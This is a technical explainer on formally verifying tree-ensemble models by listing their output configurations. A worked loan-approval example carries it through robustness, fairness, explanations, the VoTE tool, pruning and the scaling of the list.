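To intersect two boxes, the program takes the larger of the two lower ends and the smaller of the two upper ends on each feature. The boxes do not overlap if this leaves at least one feature with no possible value. For example, "income below 60" and "income 60 or more" meet at 60 but do not overlap, because only the second range includes 60.

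Chen and colleagues use this algorithm to list the cliques in their graph. It works because overlaps of boxes are boxes, so the program can treat several combined leaves as a single leaf. Devos and colleagues (2020) prove that the final list contains all output configurations and nothing else. Each listed combination is an output configuration because its box contains at least one input, and that input reaches all of its leaves. The list is complete because an input that reaches all the leaves of a configuration lies in the overlap of the first two boxes, the first three and so on. None of these overlaps is empty, so the program never drops them.

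### The cost of each step

Adding a tree requires intersecting every box in the current list with every leaf of the new tree. With d features, each intersection compares at most d pairs of intervals. A program can avoid some of this work by sending each box down the new tree and entering a branch only if part of the box satisfies the branch's condition.

The list never gets shorter as trees are added. Each box contains some input, and that input must reach a leaf of the next tree, so every box overlaps at least one of that tree's leaves. Every partial combination therefore extends to at least one complete combination, and no intermediate list is longer than the final one. If the final list has N configurations, K trees with at most n leaves each require at most K × n × N intersections. For the California housing model, with 8 trees, 32 leaves per tree and 385,214 configurations, this is just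 under 100 million, which a compiled program can do in seconds. This bound is consistent with the verification problem being NP-hard, because N can grow exponentially with the number of trees.

### The ten configurations of the loan model

Tree 1 of the loan model gives two boxes, one for incomes below 40 and one for incomes of 40 or more. Tree 2 has three leaves, so there are six pairs to check. One is empty, since an income cannot be both below 40 and at least 60. The other five are:

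- income below 40 and g = 0, with a running score of −3
- income below 40 and g = 1, with −1.5
- income from 40 to below 60 and g = 0, with 0
- income from 40 to below 60 and g = 1, with +1.5
- income of 60 or more and either value of g, with +2

Tree 3 tests only debt, which the other two trees don't use. It therefore splits each of the five boxes in two, so ten of the twelve conceivable leaf combinations are output configurations.

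| Income | g | Debt | Leaf values | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 40 | 0 | below 50 | −2 − 1 + 1 | −2 |
| below 40 | 0 | 50 or more | −2 − 1 − 1 | −4 |
| below 40 | 1 | below 50 | −2 + 0.5 + 1 | −0.5 |
| below 40 | 1 | 50 or more | −2 + 0.5 − 1 | −2.5 |
| 40 to below 60 | 0 | below 50 | 1 − 1 + 1 | +1 |
| 40 to below 60 | 0 | 50 or more | 1 − 1 − 1 | −1 |
| 40 to below 60 | 1 | below 50 | 1 + 0.5 + 1 | +2.5 |
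| 40 to below 60 | 1 | 50 or more | 1 + 0.5 − 1 | +0.5 |
| 60 or more | 0 or 1 | below 50 | 1 + 1 + 1 | +3 |
| 60 or more | 0 or 1 | 50 or more | 1 + 1 − 1 | +1 |

The lender approves applicants in five of these boxes and rejects them in the other five. Two boxes have the same score of +1, but they stay separate because applicants reach them through different leaves.

Leaf combinations can be impossible only when trees test the same features. If every tree tested its own features, as Tree 3 does, all combinations would be possible. With few features, the trees have to share them, and more combinations are impossible. Törnblom reports in *Formal Reasoning about Input-Output Relations of Tree Ensembles* that detecting these impossible combinations early makes verification significantly faster.

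### Restricting the list to a region

Many questions concern only part of the input space. To check robustness, the program starts from the box of inputs within the given radius, instead of the box of all inputs, and otherwise runs unchanged. For the applicant with income 55, debt 40 and g = 0, a radius of 10 gives incomes from 45 to 65 and debts from 30 to 50. If g stays fixed at 0, only four configurations remain:

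| Income | Debt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 65 | 30 to below 50 | +3 |
| 60 to 65 | exactly 50 | +1 |
| 45 to below 60 | 30 to below 50 | +1 |
| 45 to below 60 | exactly 50 | −1 |

The last row is the rejection that breaks robustness at radius 10.

Devos and colleagues point out that making the full list first and filtering it afterwards is inefficient because the constraints often exclude large parts of the search space. A program can safely discard a partial combination as soon as its box lies outside the region, since adding more leaves can only shrink the box.

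The region can be any box. Chen and colleagues let one feature take any value while the others stay fixed, to find features that cannot change a decision on their own. For the loan applicant, freeing only debt leaves two configurations, one of them a rejection, so debt alone can change the decision. Freeing only g also leaves two, but both are approvals. Chen and colleagues also used this method on images of handwritten digits to map the pixels that could not change the prediction on their own.

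### VoTE checks configurations one at a time

The pseudocode above keeps the whole list in memory. VoTE (Verifier of Tree Ensembles), a tool by Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, visits the same configurations depth-first. It follows one combination of leaves to the last tree, checks it, then goes back to the most recent tree with another leaf to try.

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani first described this method in *Formal Verification of Random Forests in Safety-Critical Applications*, for an earlier tool called VoRF. The program is a pipeline with one stage per tree. The first stage receives the region of interest with a score of zero. Each stage splits the region it receives according to its tree's questions, adds each piece's leaf value to its score, and passes the pieces on one by one. For a random forest, a final step divides the sum by the number of trees. A separate property checker then examines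 each finished box and its output. If the property holds, the program continues to the next box. Otherwise, it stops and reports the box as a counterexample.

In the loan example at radius 10, the program might first take the high-income leaf of Tree 2 and find scores of +3 and +1. It would then return to Tree 2, take the leaf for lower incomes with g = 0, and find +1 and then −1. In a different order, it could have found the rejection first and stopped after one configuration. When the property holds, the order of leaves makes no difference to this kind of walk, because the program has to visit all of them.

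Users can write new property checkers for VoTE without changing the rest of the tool. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2021), in *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles*, used VoTE to check ten requirements for a prototype system that advises pilots how to avoid collisions. For instance, if the system has just advised a weak left turn and the vertical separation is large, it must either repeat that advice or report that there is no conflict. They removed every violation of the requirements from the data before training boosted ensembles on it, but VoTE still found models that violated four of the requirements.

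A depth-first walk needs little memory because it holds only the current combination and its place in each tree. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani measured this on random forests that classify handwritten digits, with a limit of 60 seconds per image. When they increased the number of depth-5 trees from 25 to 75, the total time rose from 3 seconds to more than two hours, but peak memory rose only from 65 to 68 megabytes. Silva, another verifier that splits the input space into ever smaller regions, needed about 51 gigabytes for the 75-tree forest.

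The low memory use also makes it practical to run many walks at once. Boxes in different parts of the input space are independent, so separate processors can handle them. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani divided the images among 32 processor cores, which made their slowest experiment 26.5 times faster and used 1.5 times the memory. The analysis timed out on a few more images, which they attribute to interference between the cores.

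### Early pruning

Often the answer for a region is clear before the walk reaches the last tree. The sum of every tree's highest leaf value is an upper bound on the score, and the sum of the lowest values is a lower bound. For the loan model, the seven leaves give bounds of −4 and +3, which are enough to prove, without any enumeration, a property that requires only that scores stay between −5 and +5.

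In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles*, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani extended VoTE to compute such bounds after every split. The property checker can now return "pass", "fail" or "unsure", and VoTE splits a region further only if the result is "unsure". Once VoTE has used all the trees, the score is exact and the checker always returns "pass" or "fail".

Suppose we only want to know which applicants the lender approves, so only the sign of the score matters. For incomes below 40, Tree 1 gives −2, Tree 2 adds at most 0.5 and Tree 3 adds at most 1. The score is at most −0.5, so the program can mark the whole region as rejected and skip its four configurations. For incomes of 60 or more, the first two trees give +2 and Tree 3 can subtract at most 1, so everyone is approved. Applicants with incomes from 40 to below 60 and g = 1 are also approved, because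 their score is at least +0.5. The program needs to check Tree 3's leaves only for incomes from 40 to below 60 with g = 0, where the first two trees add up to 0. It finishes with five regions instead of ten.

Pruning can greatly reduce the time needed to verify trained models. In one experiment, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani used models that predict whether two moving vehicles will collide, and checked robustness around 3,000 test cases. For a random forest with 25 trees of depth 15, pruning cut the time from 1,637 seconds to 2. In an experiment on digit images, where only a small window of pixels could change at a time, it cut the time for a forest with 50 trees of depth 5 from almost six hours to 91 seconds. Boosted models gained less on the images. The time for the largest, with 75 trees of depth 10, fell from 689 to 183 seconds.

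### The order of the trees

The program can process the trees in any order, because the order does not change the overlap of a set of boxes or the sum of their values. For a full list, the order affects only the intermediate steps. The loan model needs 16 intersections after the first tree in the order 1, 2, 3, and 18 in the order 3, 2, 1.

With pruning, the order of the trees matters more. If the program starts with Tree 3, it cannot settle the decision in either debt range. After it uses Tree 2, three of the six regions are still open, and it ends up with nine regions instead of five. Starting with Tree 1 is better because its leaf values are furthest apart, so its output removes the most uncertainty about the score.

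VoTE processes the trees in the order they appear in the model file, and Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani note that users can change this order by rearranging the file. But because of rounding, the sum of the trees' outputs can depend on their order, so a guarantee about the deployed program would then require that program to add them in the new order too.

### Keeping the list

A depth-first walk can check several properties at once if the user chooses them in advance, but checking another property later requires another walk. Pruning makes the results even more specific to one property. The five regions above show whom the lender approves, but not whether an approved applicant's score is +0.5 or +3.

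Storing the full list, as in *OC-space*, avoids having to compute it again. The boxes of the California housing model would take about 25 megabytes, with eight features, two ends per interval and four bytes per number. *Counterfactual Maps* (2026) also represents an ensemble as a set of separate boxes, and organises them so that a program can quickly find the nearest box with a desired decision. A rejected applicant could use this to find the smallest change that would lead to approval.

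A decision diagram resembles a tree but is more compact because it stores identical parts only once. In principle, one diagram can represent the sum of a whole ensemble, but Naik and colleagues found that building it exhausts the computer's memory as the trees become deeper or more numerous.

Researchers have disagreed about whether listing every leaf combination is realistic. In 2020, Devos and colleagues called it intractable in practice and designed a search that builds only the relevant parts of the list. *OC-space* reports that listing every combination is often feasible.

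## How can one list answer several verification questions?

The list of output configurations depends only on the trees, so it stays the same whether a user asks about robustness or fairness. Each entry holds a combination of leaves, the box of inputs that reach them and the score those inputs get. *OC-space*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, bases a general approach to verification on this fact. According to its abstract, most research targets one specific task at a time, but a wide variety of existing tasks become simple searches through the list, each taking time linear or quadratic in the list's length.

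The definitions of robustness, sensitivity and demographic parity are enough to derive such searches for the loan model's ten configurations. Checking whether the scores stay within a plausible range is even simpler. One pass through the list finds the lowest score, −4, and the highest, +3. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani used a range check like this to introduce VoTE, which goes through the same configurations without storing them.

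The time a search takes depends on how many unknown inputs the property involves. If there is only one, such as a nearby applicant who receives a different decision, a program can examine each of the N configurations separately, in time proportional to N. Sensitivity involves two unknown inputs, so the program has to examine pairs of configurations, of which there are N(N − 1)/2.

### The nearest rejection

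To find the minimal perturbation for an approved applicant, a program measures the distance to every rejected box and takes the smallest. As for a leaf of a single tree, the distance to a box is the largest gap on any feature. For the applicant with income 55, debt 40 and g = 0, the five rejected boxes give these gaps:

| Rejected box | Gap in income | Gap in debt | Gap in g | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
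| income below 40, g = 0, debt below 50 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| income below 40, g = 0, debt 50 or more | 15 | 10 | 0 | 15 |
| income below 40, g = 1, debt below 50 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 15 |
| income below 40, g = 1, debt 50 or more | 15 | 10 | 1 | 15 |
| income 40 to below 60, g = 0, debt 50 or more | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The nearest rejection comes from raising the debt to 50, a distance of 10, so r* is 10. In the other four rows, the income has to fall by slightly more than 15, because a fall of exactly 15 leaves it at 40 and it must be below 40. The earlier proof that r* is 10 needed a counterexample at that distance and a separate argument that no closer one exists. Searching the list establishes both, because the five boxes contain every applicant whom the lender would reject.

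The same gaps work for other measures of distance. Suppose the lender counts a change in income only half as much as a change in debt. The first row then has a distance of 7.5, and the nearest rejection is reached by changing income instead. Straight-line distance works too, because the list contains the overlaps between leaves and the program measures the distance to them directly. Straight-line distance was a problem in the graph of leaves because two leaves can each be within reach while their overlap is not.

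For N boxes and d features, the search computes at most N × d gaps. The California housing model has 385,214 configurations and eight features, so the search computes at most about 3.1 million gaps, which takes well under a second.

### Pairs of applicants

To check whether the model is sensitive to g, the program looks for an approved box and a rejected box that overlap on income and debt. It does not need to compare their values of g. Two boxes never share a point, so if they overlap on every other feature, they cannot overlap on g.

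The ten configurations form 45 pairs. In 20 of these, both boxes have the same decision, which leaves 25 to compare. Four of the five rejected boxes contain only incomes below 40, and no approved box contains any, so none of the four overlaps an approved box. The fifth contains applicants with an income from 40 to below 60, a debt of 50 or more and g = 0, who score −1. One approved box overlaps it on income and debt, covering the same ranges with g = 1, and its applicants score +0.5.

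The loan model is therefore sensitive to g. Switching g did not change the decision for the applicant with income 55 and debt 40, but it would if the debt were 60. The search finds all the affected applicants, not just one example. They are the applicants with an income from 40 to below 60 and a debt of 50 or more. Zhao and colleagues rely on the same fact in their method for measuring unfairness. They show that one can construct the region of counterexamples for any two boxes, and that checking every pair of boxes finds all of these regions. To avoid checking every pair, they write a logical formula whose solutions are exactly the pairs that contain counterexamples, and use an SMT solver to find them.

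Because the list includes the scores, the program can also apply the confidence margin p of Ahmad and colleagues. The sigmoid function turns the scores of the sensitive pair into 0.62 and 0.27. The approval is only 0.12 above 0.5, so the pair counts as a violation only for margins up to about 0.12. The list also shows that having g = 1 instead of g = 0 raises the score by 1.5 for everyone with an income below 60 and makes no difference above that. The increase changes the decision only in the region just found.

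Global robustness above a confidence threshold κ is also a property of pairs of inputs. To check it, a program looks for two boxes with different decisions and confidence above κ, and measures the gap between their intervals on each feature. For the loan model, it finds a violation at κ = 0.8 for any radius above zero. With g = 1, an applicant with income 40 and debt 49.9 scores +2.5, while one with income 39.9 and debt 50 scores −2.5. The model's confidence is about 92% for both decisions, although the applicants differ by only 0.1 in income and 0.1 in debt.

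The number of pairs quickly becomes large as the list grows. The California housing model has about 74 billion. At a billion comparisons per second, checking them would take over a minute if one comparison ruled out each pair, and about ten minutes if every pair needed all eight features compared. For a list of ten million configurations, even one comparison per pair would take about 14 hours.

### Approval rates

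The program calculates an approval rate by adding the probabilities of the approved boxes. Suppose income and debt are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 100 in both groups. Then the probability of a box within a group is the fraction of the income range it covers times the fraction of the debt range it covers.

With g = 0, the lender approves applicants with incomes from 40 to below 60 only if their debt is below 50, which has probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. It also approves everyone with an income of 60 or more, which has probability 0.4, so the approval rate is 0.5. With g = 1, it approves everyone with an income of 40 or more, so the rate is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. The gap between the groups is 10 percentage points.

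This gap equals the probability of the region where g changes the decision, 0.2 × 0.5, because both groups have the same incomes and debts and g = 1 never turns an approval into a rejection. If g = 1 helped some applicants and hurt others equally often, the approval rates would be the same even if there were many sensitive pairs.

The calculation takes linear time because each box needs only one multiplication per feature. Non-uniform distributions are no harder if the features are independent within each group, because the program looks up the probability of each interval and multiplies as before.

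If the features depend on each other, the list and the separate distributions of income and debt are not enough to calculate the approval gap. Suppose both are still uniform overall, but everyone with an income from 40 to below 60 has a debt of 50 or more. The lender then approves 40% of applicants with g = 0 and 60% of those with g = 1, a gap of 20 percentage points. If everyone in that income range has a debt below 50 instead, the boxes and the separate distributions stay the same, but both approval rates are 60%.

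The program therefore needs the probability of each box under the joint distribution of all features, which can be hard to compute. For example, Bayesian networks are a common model of dependent features, and computing the probability of a single box under such a network is #P-hard in general. The approval rate can then be hard to calculate even when the list has a manageable length.

### Features that fix a decision

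*Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2026) defines an abductive explanation as a set of features whose values guarantee a decision, whatever values the other features take. Removing any one feature from the set breaks this guarantee. A contrastive explanation is a set of features, none of them unnecessary, whose values can be changed to alter the decision while the rest stay fixed.

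Finding an explanation is a verification problem much like checking robustness. In a robustness check, every feature may change a little. When finding an explanation, some features may take any value and the others stay fixed. In both cases, the allowed inputs form a box, and the task is to check whether it overlaps a box with a different decision.

Izza and colleagues give a simple algorithm for finding one abductive explanation. It starts with all the features and tries to remove them one at a time. If the remaining features still guarantee the decision, the removed feature stays out, and otherwise it goes back in. For the loan applicant with income 55, debt 40 and g = 0, the algorithm goes through these steps:

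- Without g, the program looks for a rejected box that contains income 55 and debt 40. There is none, so g stays out.
- Without debt, income 55 alone would have to guarantee approval. The last box in the table contains that income, so debt goes back in.
- Without income, debt 40 alone would have to guarantee approval. The first box contains that debt, so income goes back in.

The explanation is therefore {income, debt}. Anyone with income 55 and debt 40 gets a loan, whatever the value of g.

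With the full list, the program can find every explanation in one pass through the table. For each rejected box, it notes the features on which the applicant lies outside the box. In table order, these sets are {income}, {income, debt}, {income, g}, {income, debt, g} and {debt}. Changing the features in any of these sets can lead to a rejection. Three of the sets contain a smaller one, so the contrastive explanations are the other two, {income} and {debt}.

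An abductive explanation has to exclude every rejected box, so it must fix at least one feature from each contrastive explanation. Here, that means fixing both income and debt. This relationship holds in general, and Izza and colleagues use it to move between the two types of explanation. With many features, finding the smallest abductive explanation from these sets can be hard, but the simple algorithm always finds one from which no feature can be removed.

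Explanations can also reveal discrimination against individuals. An applicant with income 55, debt 60 and g = 1 gets a loan, and the only abductive explanation is {income, g}. The debt is irrelevant, but belonging to group 1 is part of the reason for the approval. In general, {g} is a contrastive explanation exactly when switching g changes the decision for that applicant, and every abductive explanation must then include g.

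Izza and colleagues also give an example of a boosted model that classifies iris flowers into three species by the size of their petals and sepals. It has two trees for each species and predicts the species with the highest total. One flower has a petal length of 1.4, which fixes the total for *setosa* at about 0.72. Whatever the other measurements are, *versicolor* can reach at most 0.64 and *virginica* gets −0.42. The petal length alone is therefore a complete explanation for the prediction *setosa*. A list of configurations also works for a model with several classes, as long as each entry stores one total per class.

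Without a list, checking an explanation means proving that the chosen features are sufficient, a coNP problem, and that none of them is unnecessary, an NP problem. Izza and colleagues prove that the combined problem is complete for D^P, the class of problems that pair an NP question with a coNP question. Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2026) describe formal explanations as logically rigorous but limited by how poorly automated reasoning scales. With a list, both checks are linear searches, and the difficulty shifts to making and storing the list.

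### Skipping boxes with a spatial index

The abstract of *OC-space* also reports that spatial index structures make the searches more efficient. A spatial index arranges objects by location so that a program can find those in one area without looking at all of them. For example, digital maps use these indexes to find nearby restaurants.

The R-tree is an index for boxes that groups neighbouring boxes and stores the smallest box enclosing each group. It then groups these enclosing boxes in the same way, until a single box encloses everything. If a search region does not overlap a group's enclosing box, it cannot overlap any box in the group, so the program skips the whole group.

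For the loan model, we could form three groups: four boxes with incomes below 40, four with incomes from 40 to below 60, and two with incomes of 60 or more. We also store each group's lowest and highest score. To find the nearest rejection for the applicant with income 55, debt 40 and g = 0, the program starts with the middle group, which encloses the applicant. It checks the four boxes there and finds the rejection at distance 10. It can then skip the low-income group, which is at least 15 away. It can also skip the high-income group, which is only 5 away but contains no rejections because its lowest score is +1.

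Grouping saves little work on a list of ten boxes but more on longer lists. With up to 50 members per group, four levels can cover 6.25 million boxes. A search that follows a single path through the groups examines about 200 boxes, whereas a full scan of the California housing list examines 385,214.

An index can also speed up the search for sensitive pairs, because the program no longer has to compare each rejected box with every approved one. For each rejected box, the program widens the box to include both values of g, then uses the index to find any approved boxes that overlap it. In the loan model, doing this for the fifth rejected box finds its approved counterpart directly.

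In the worst case, however, a search with an index is no faster than a full scan. This is more likely when there are many features, because each box then usually leaves many of them unrestricted. The boxes enclosing the groups are therefore wide and overlap heavily, so the program has to open most of the groups. Checking sensitivity to several protected features causes a similar problem, because the program has to widen the boxes along each of those features.

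### One list or one query per question

Another way to answer many types of question is to write each as an optimisation problem or logical formula and give it to a solver. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* does this with a separate query for each physical requirement. Izza and colleagues developed a logical encoding that covers boosted trees as well as random forests that vote or average. They use the same approach for explanations, fairness and robustness, and report that it often outperforms earlier methods based on SMT solvers.

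An encoding describes each tree separately, so it stays compact even when the trees can combine in an enormous number of ways. However, each question requires a new search, even if the solver can sometimes reuse intermediate results. For example, the removal algorithm for explanations needs one solver query per feature for each applicant. With a list, most of the computation is done once, before the first question.

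Suppose making the list takes time C, a solver takes time t per question, and a search through the list takes time u. The list saves time overall if the number of questions is greater than

C / (t − u),

provided that a search through the list is faster than the solver. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the MILP method of Kantchelian and colleagues took an average of 0.012 seconds per input on a breast cancer dataset. Against a solver that fast, a list that took ten minutes to make would pay off only after 50,000 questions, even if searching it took no time at all. On the HIGGS dataset, the same method took 68 minutes per input, so a ten-minute list would pay off with the first question. But models on which solvers are slow are often large, and their lists may be too long to make.

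The abstract of *OC-space* reports that its generic approach "can be faster" than methods designed for a single task, which is a claim about only some cases. A specialised method can ignore anything irrelevant to its question, whereas a full list includes every configuration. For a single applicant and a small radius, listing only the nearby configurations will usually be quicker than listing them all.

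The list is most useful for answering many questions about the same model. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* studies such a case, in which a tree ensemble chooses actions in a planning problem. The method groups the possible situations and considers every step that could lead from one group to another. For each step, it must check whether the same ensemble would choose the corresponding action in at least one situation.

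Some conditions link several features, so the inputs to search no longer form a box. The program can still use the list, but it has to do slightly more work for each entry. For example, a regulator might ask whether the lender ever approves someone whose debt is greater than their income. For each approved box, the program compares the highest debt with the lowest income in that box. It finds that the lender does approve such people, since an applicant with income 60 and debt 90 scores +1.

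Stored scores also make it easy to test changes to the decision rule. Suppose the lender approved only scores above 0.75 instead of above zero. The box with g = 1 and a score of +0.5 would become a rejection, and no other decision would change. The sensitive pair would disappear, and under the uniform distribution both groups would have an approval rate of 50%. The program can get these results by relabelling the ten entries, whereas a solver would need a new query for every threshold.

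Changing the trees requires more work. If only the leaf values change, the boxes stay valid and the program just recalculates the scores. If training adds new trees, the program can continue from the existing list and split its boxes further. But if a bank retrains the whole model, the thresholds change and the program has to make a new list.

Decision diagrams involve a similar trade-off. A single diagram for the whole ensemble scales poorly, but Naik and colleagues found it faster on small models. When a full list is too long, a program can list only the configurations in the part of the input space that the questions share. In the loan model, the four configurations with incomes from 40 to below 60 are enough to find the sensitive pair, but the approval rates also depend on the other six.

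## How long does the list become in practice?

The number of output configurations depends on how many trees the ensemble has, how many leaves each tree has and how often different trees test the same features. For example, an ensemble might have 100 trees with one split, and therefore two leaves, each. If each tree tests a different feature, all 2^100 (about 1.3 × 10^30) combinations of leaves are possible. If all the trees test income, at most 101 are possible, because the thresholds divide the income axis into at most 101 intervals and all applicants within an interval reach the same leaves. In general, K one-split trees have 2^K configurations if they all test different features, but at most K + 1 if they all test the same one.

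Most ensembles lie between these extremes. If the trees divide evenly among d features and no two share a threshold, each feature has K/d + 1 intervals, and the number of configurations is (K/d + 1)^d:

| Features | Output configurations of 100 one-split trees |
|---|---|
| 1 | 101 |
| 2 | 2,601 |
| 4 | 456,976 |
| 10 | about 2.6 × 10^10 |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10^30 |

Adding a deeper tree with 32 leaves makes the list 32 times as long if the tree tests only features that no earlier tree has used. If it tests features that earlier trees have used, the list grows by a smaller factor, because many boxes are already narrow on those features and overlap only a few of the new tree's leaves.

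For the California housing data, Devos and colleagues counted 62,248 output configurations with six trees, 173,826 with seven and 385,214 with eight. Each tree can have up to 32 leaves, but the seventh tree multiplied the count by just 2.8 and the eighth by 2.2, because the trees share only eight features.

Over this range, the count grows roughly with the sixth power of the number of trees. If that continued, 20 trees would have about 94 million configurations and 100 trees about 1.5 trillion. At 64 bytes per box, the first list would take 6 gigabytes and the second 94 terabytes. This projection is uncertain because it rests on only three measurements. Ensembles of this size are common, and the main experiments of Devos and colleagues used 20 to 100 trees with depths from 5 to 8.

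Published counts are not always comparable, because some include impossible combinations. For example, Zhao and colleagues give 24 path tuples for a model whose trees have 3, 4 and 2 leaves, which is simply the product of the three numbers.

### Trees, conditions and features

Törnblom names the number of trees and their depth as the main sources of difficulty. Naik and colleagues consider the total number of split conditions a better measure. Some experiments with random forests suggest that the number of distinct conditions and the number of features they cover also matter.

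Murtovi (2025), in *Compilation-Based Explainability of Tree Ensembles*, measured how long it takes to combine all the trees of a forest into one diagram, a task that becomes harder as the number of possible leaf combinations grows. These are four of the 19 forests, all with a maximum depth of 4:

| Dataset | Trees | Features | Nodes in the forest | Different conditions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
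| xd6 | 100 | 9 | 2,904 | 9 | 0.16 s |
| iris | 100 | 4 | 1,200 | 94 | 4.1 s |
| banknote | 100 | 4 | 1,998 | 614 | 151 s |
| twonorm | 15 | 29 | 465 | 225 | 6,028 s |

The largest forest in the table was the quickest to combine. Its 100 trees repeat the same nine conditions, which can divide the inputs into at most 2^9 = 512 groups, however many trees there are.

The twonorm forest has the fewest trees and nodes, yet it took 40 times as long as the banknote forest, which has almost three times as many different conditions. Much of this difference comes from the number of features. If the 614 banknote conditions are spread evenly over four features, they cut the input space into about 6 × 10^8 cells. The 225 twonorm conditions, spread evenly over 29 features, give more than 10^27 cells. These are upper limits on the number of output configurations, because several cells can belong to the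 same configuration.

### VoTE on six features and on 784

The vehicle collision models used to test VoTE have six features, while the handwritten digit models have 784, one for each pixel. In their 2019 study, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani checked the robustness of the collision models, allowing each feature to change by up to 0.05 on a normalised scale. They then repeated the experiment after adding 25 slightly altered copies of every training example to try to make the models more robust.

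| Model | Depth | Trees | Time, original data | Time, with altered copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted | 5 | 20 | 1 s | 2 s |
| Boosted | 15 | 25 | 511 s | 1,642 s |
| Random forest | 10 | 25 | 286 s | 904 s |
| Random forest | 20 | 20 | 367 s | 7,640 s |
| Random forest | 20 | 25 | 2,520 s | 53,387 s |

For the largest forest, the extra data raised the share of robust test cases only from 29.6% to 32.7%, but increased the verification time from 42 minutes to almost 15 hours. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani inspected the trees and found that many branches in the original forests ended before the maximum depth. A depth of 20 allows about a million leaves, but a tree trained on 30,000 examples can have at most 30,000, since each leaf needs at least one example. More data lets the trees grow closer to their permitted size.

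The boosted models had far fewer configurations than forests with the same depth and number of trees. A likely reason is that CatBoost, the library used to train them, normally uses the same condition at every node on a level. A tree of depth 10 therefore has up to 1,024 leaves but only ten different conditions.

Robustness checks cover only small regions of the input space, but VoTE's check that every predicted probability lies between 0 and 1 covers all of it. For the forests, VoTE proved this in a fraction of a second using simple bounds on the output. For the boosted models, the bounds were too loose, so VoTE had to visit every configuration. With 25 trees, this took 9 seconds at depth 5, 15 minutes at depth 10 and almost two and a half hours at depth 15.

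On the digit images, the list could be completed only for ensembles of up to four trees of depth 10. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani stopped the run with five trees after 72 hours. The images have so many pixels that the trees rarely test the same ones. Five trees of depth 10 have up to 2^50, or about 10^15, combinations of leaves, and a program that checked a billion per second would need 13 days. The growth showed no sign of slowing as trees were added, whereas on the collision data each additional tree multiplied the count by less than the one before.

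*OC-space* reports that listing every configuration is often feasible, and these experiments suggest that feasibility depends heavily on the number of features. Among the models that Devos and colleagues used, a full list seems plausible for one with five features and 20 trees of depth 6, but not for another with 33 features and 100 trees of depth 8, unless pruning first makes that ensemble much smaller.

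### Smaller regions and time limits

Restricting the search to a region made verification feasible on the digit images. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani allowed slight changes only within a window of 5 × 5 pixels, which they moved across the image. VoTE then checked the whole test set for a boosted model with 300 trees of depth 5 in 26 minutes. The resulting guarantee is weaker because it does not cover simultaneous changes to pixels in distant parts of the image.

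The search order also affects how long a check takes. Entering the smaller part of each split first made the robustness checks on digit forests about 4 to 11 times faster than always starting with the left or the right branch. In the probability check on the collision models, where there was no counterexample to find, the speedup was at most a factor of 1.2.

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani limited VoTE to 60 seconds per image in their 2021 experiments, which left some images undecided. For the forest with 75 trees of depth 5, 84 of roughly 10,000 images were undecided, and these took 5,040 of the experiment's 7,860 seconds. For a boosted model with 150 trees of depth 10, VoTE left 68 images undecided, although its peak memory was only 231 megabytes. A program that keeps the whole list may run out of memory before it reaches a time limit.

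With pruning, even an ensemble with a huge number of possible combinations can be quick to verify. The aircraft collision avoidance models had 200 trees of depth 10, yet VoTE checked most of the ten requirements in about a second per model. One requirement took about half a minute and another about ten minutes. A program may therefore have to visit more or less of the list depending on the property as well as the model.

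A list that is incomplete when time runs out can still prove something. Any counterexample on it is genuine, and any property that concerns single inputs holds wherever the program has finished checking. Suppose a program lists the loan model's configurations for incomes below 40 and for incomes of 60 or more, then runs out of time. If income and debt are uniformly distributed, the finished regions contain 80% of applicants. The lender rejects everyone in the first region and approves everyone in the second, so the approval rate in each group must lie between 40% and 60%. The gap between the groups is at most 20 percentage points. (The full list gives 10.)

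The partial list also bounds the minimal perturbation. For an applicant with income 80, the nearest known rejections are 40 away and the nearest unlisted region is 20 away, so the minimal perturbation lies between 20 and 40. Switching g does not change a person's income, so the two members of a sensitive pair are either both in finished regions or both in the missing one. The finished regions contain no sensitive pairs, which proves that g makes no difference to the decision for at least 80% of applicants.

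Shortening the list to the configurations that real data reach would be unsafe, because it would probably leave out many of the counterexamples that a verifier needs to find. Devos and colleagues hypothesize that adversarial attacks exploit configurations very different from those in the training data. They therefore detect attacks by counting how many of a new input's leaves differ from those of the most similar training example with the same predicted class. This method detected attacks better than the alternatives they tested.

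### Merging the trees into one diagram

Another remedy is to compile the ensemble into a single decision diagram, which stores identical parts only once and drops any question whose two answers lead to the same part.

A diagram can represent the loan model's decisions with four tests. It first tests whether income is below 40 (reject), then whether it is 60 or more (approve). For the remaining applicants, it tests whether g is 1 (approve) and then whether debt is below 50. The four tests and two possible decisions make six nodes. A diagram that returns the exact scores needs 18 nodes, nine for tests and nine for the different scores. Only the two boxes with a score of +1 can share a leaf.

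The difference matters because a program has to add up scores or votes before it can determine the decisions. The basic method that Murtovi tested turns each tree of a random forest into a small diagram and adds these diagrams one by one, removing impossible paths after each addition. The leaves of the growing diagram hold the number of votes for each class. After adding all the trees, the program replaces these counts with the winning class, and many more parts of the diagram become identical.

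Before this last step, the diagram was at least ten times as large as the result in nine of the 19 cases, and 141 times as large in the worst case. Compilation took between 0.15 seconds and just over two hours on a machine with 502 gigabytes of memory. The slowest case was a forest with 100 trees, seven features and five classes.

Murtovi sped up compilation by no longer counting votes once the winner is certain. The most precise version works out, for each path, which votes the remaining trees can still cast. It made compilation 3.6 times faster on average. A lookup table that predicts the winner from the training data made it 52 times faster, but lowered accuracy on the test data by an average of 0.8 percentage points. A diagram built on such predictions may decide some cases differently from the forest, so a proof about the diagram does not apply to the forest. It would apply to the bank's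 decisions only if the bank used the diagram to make them.

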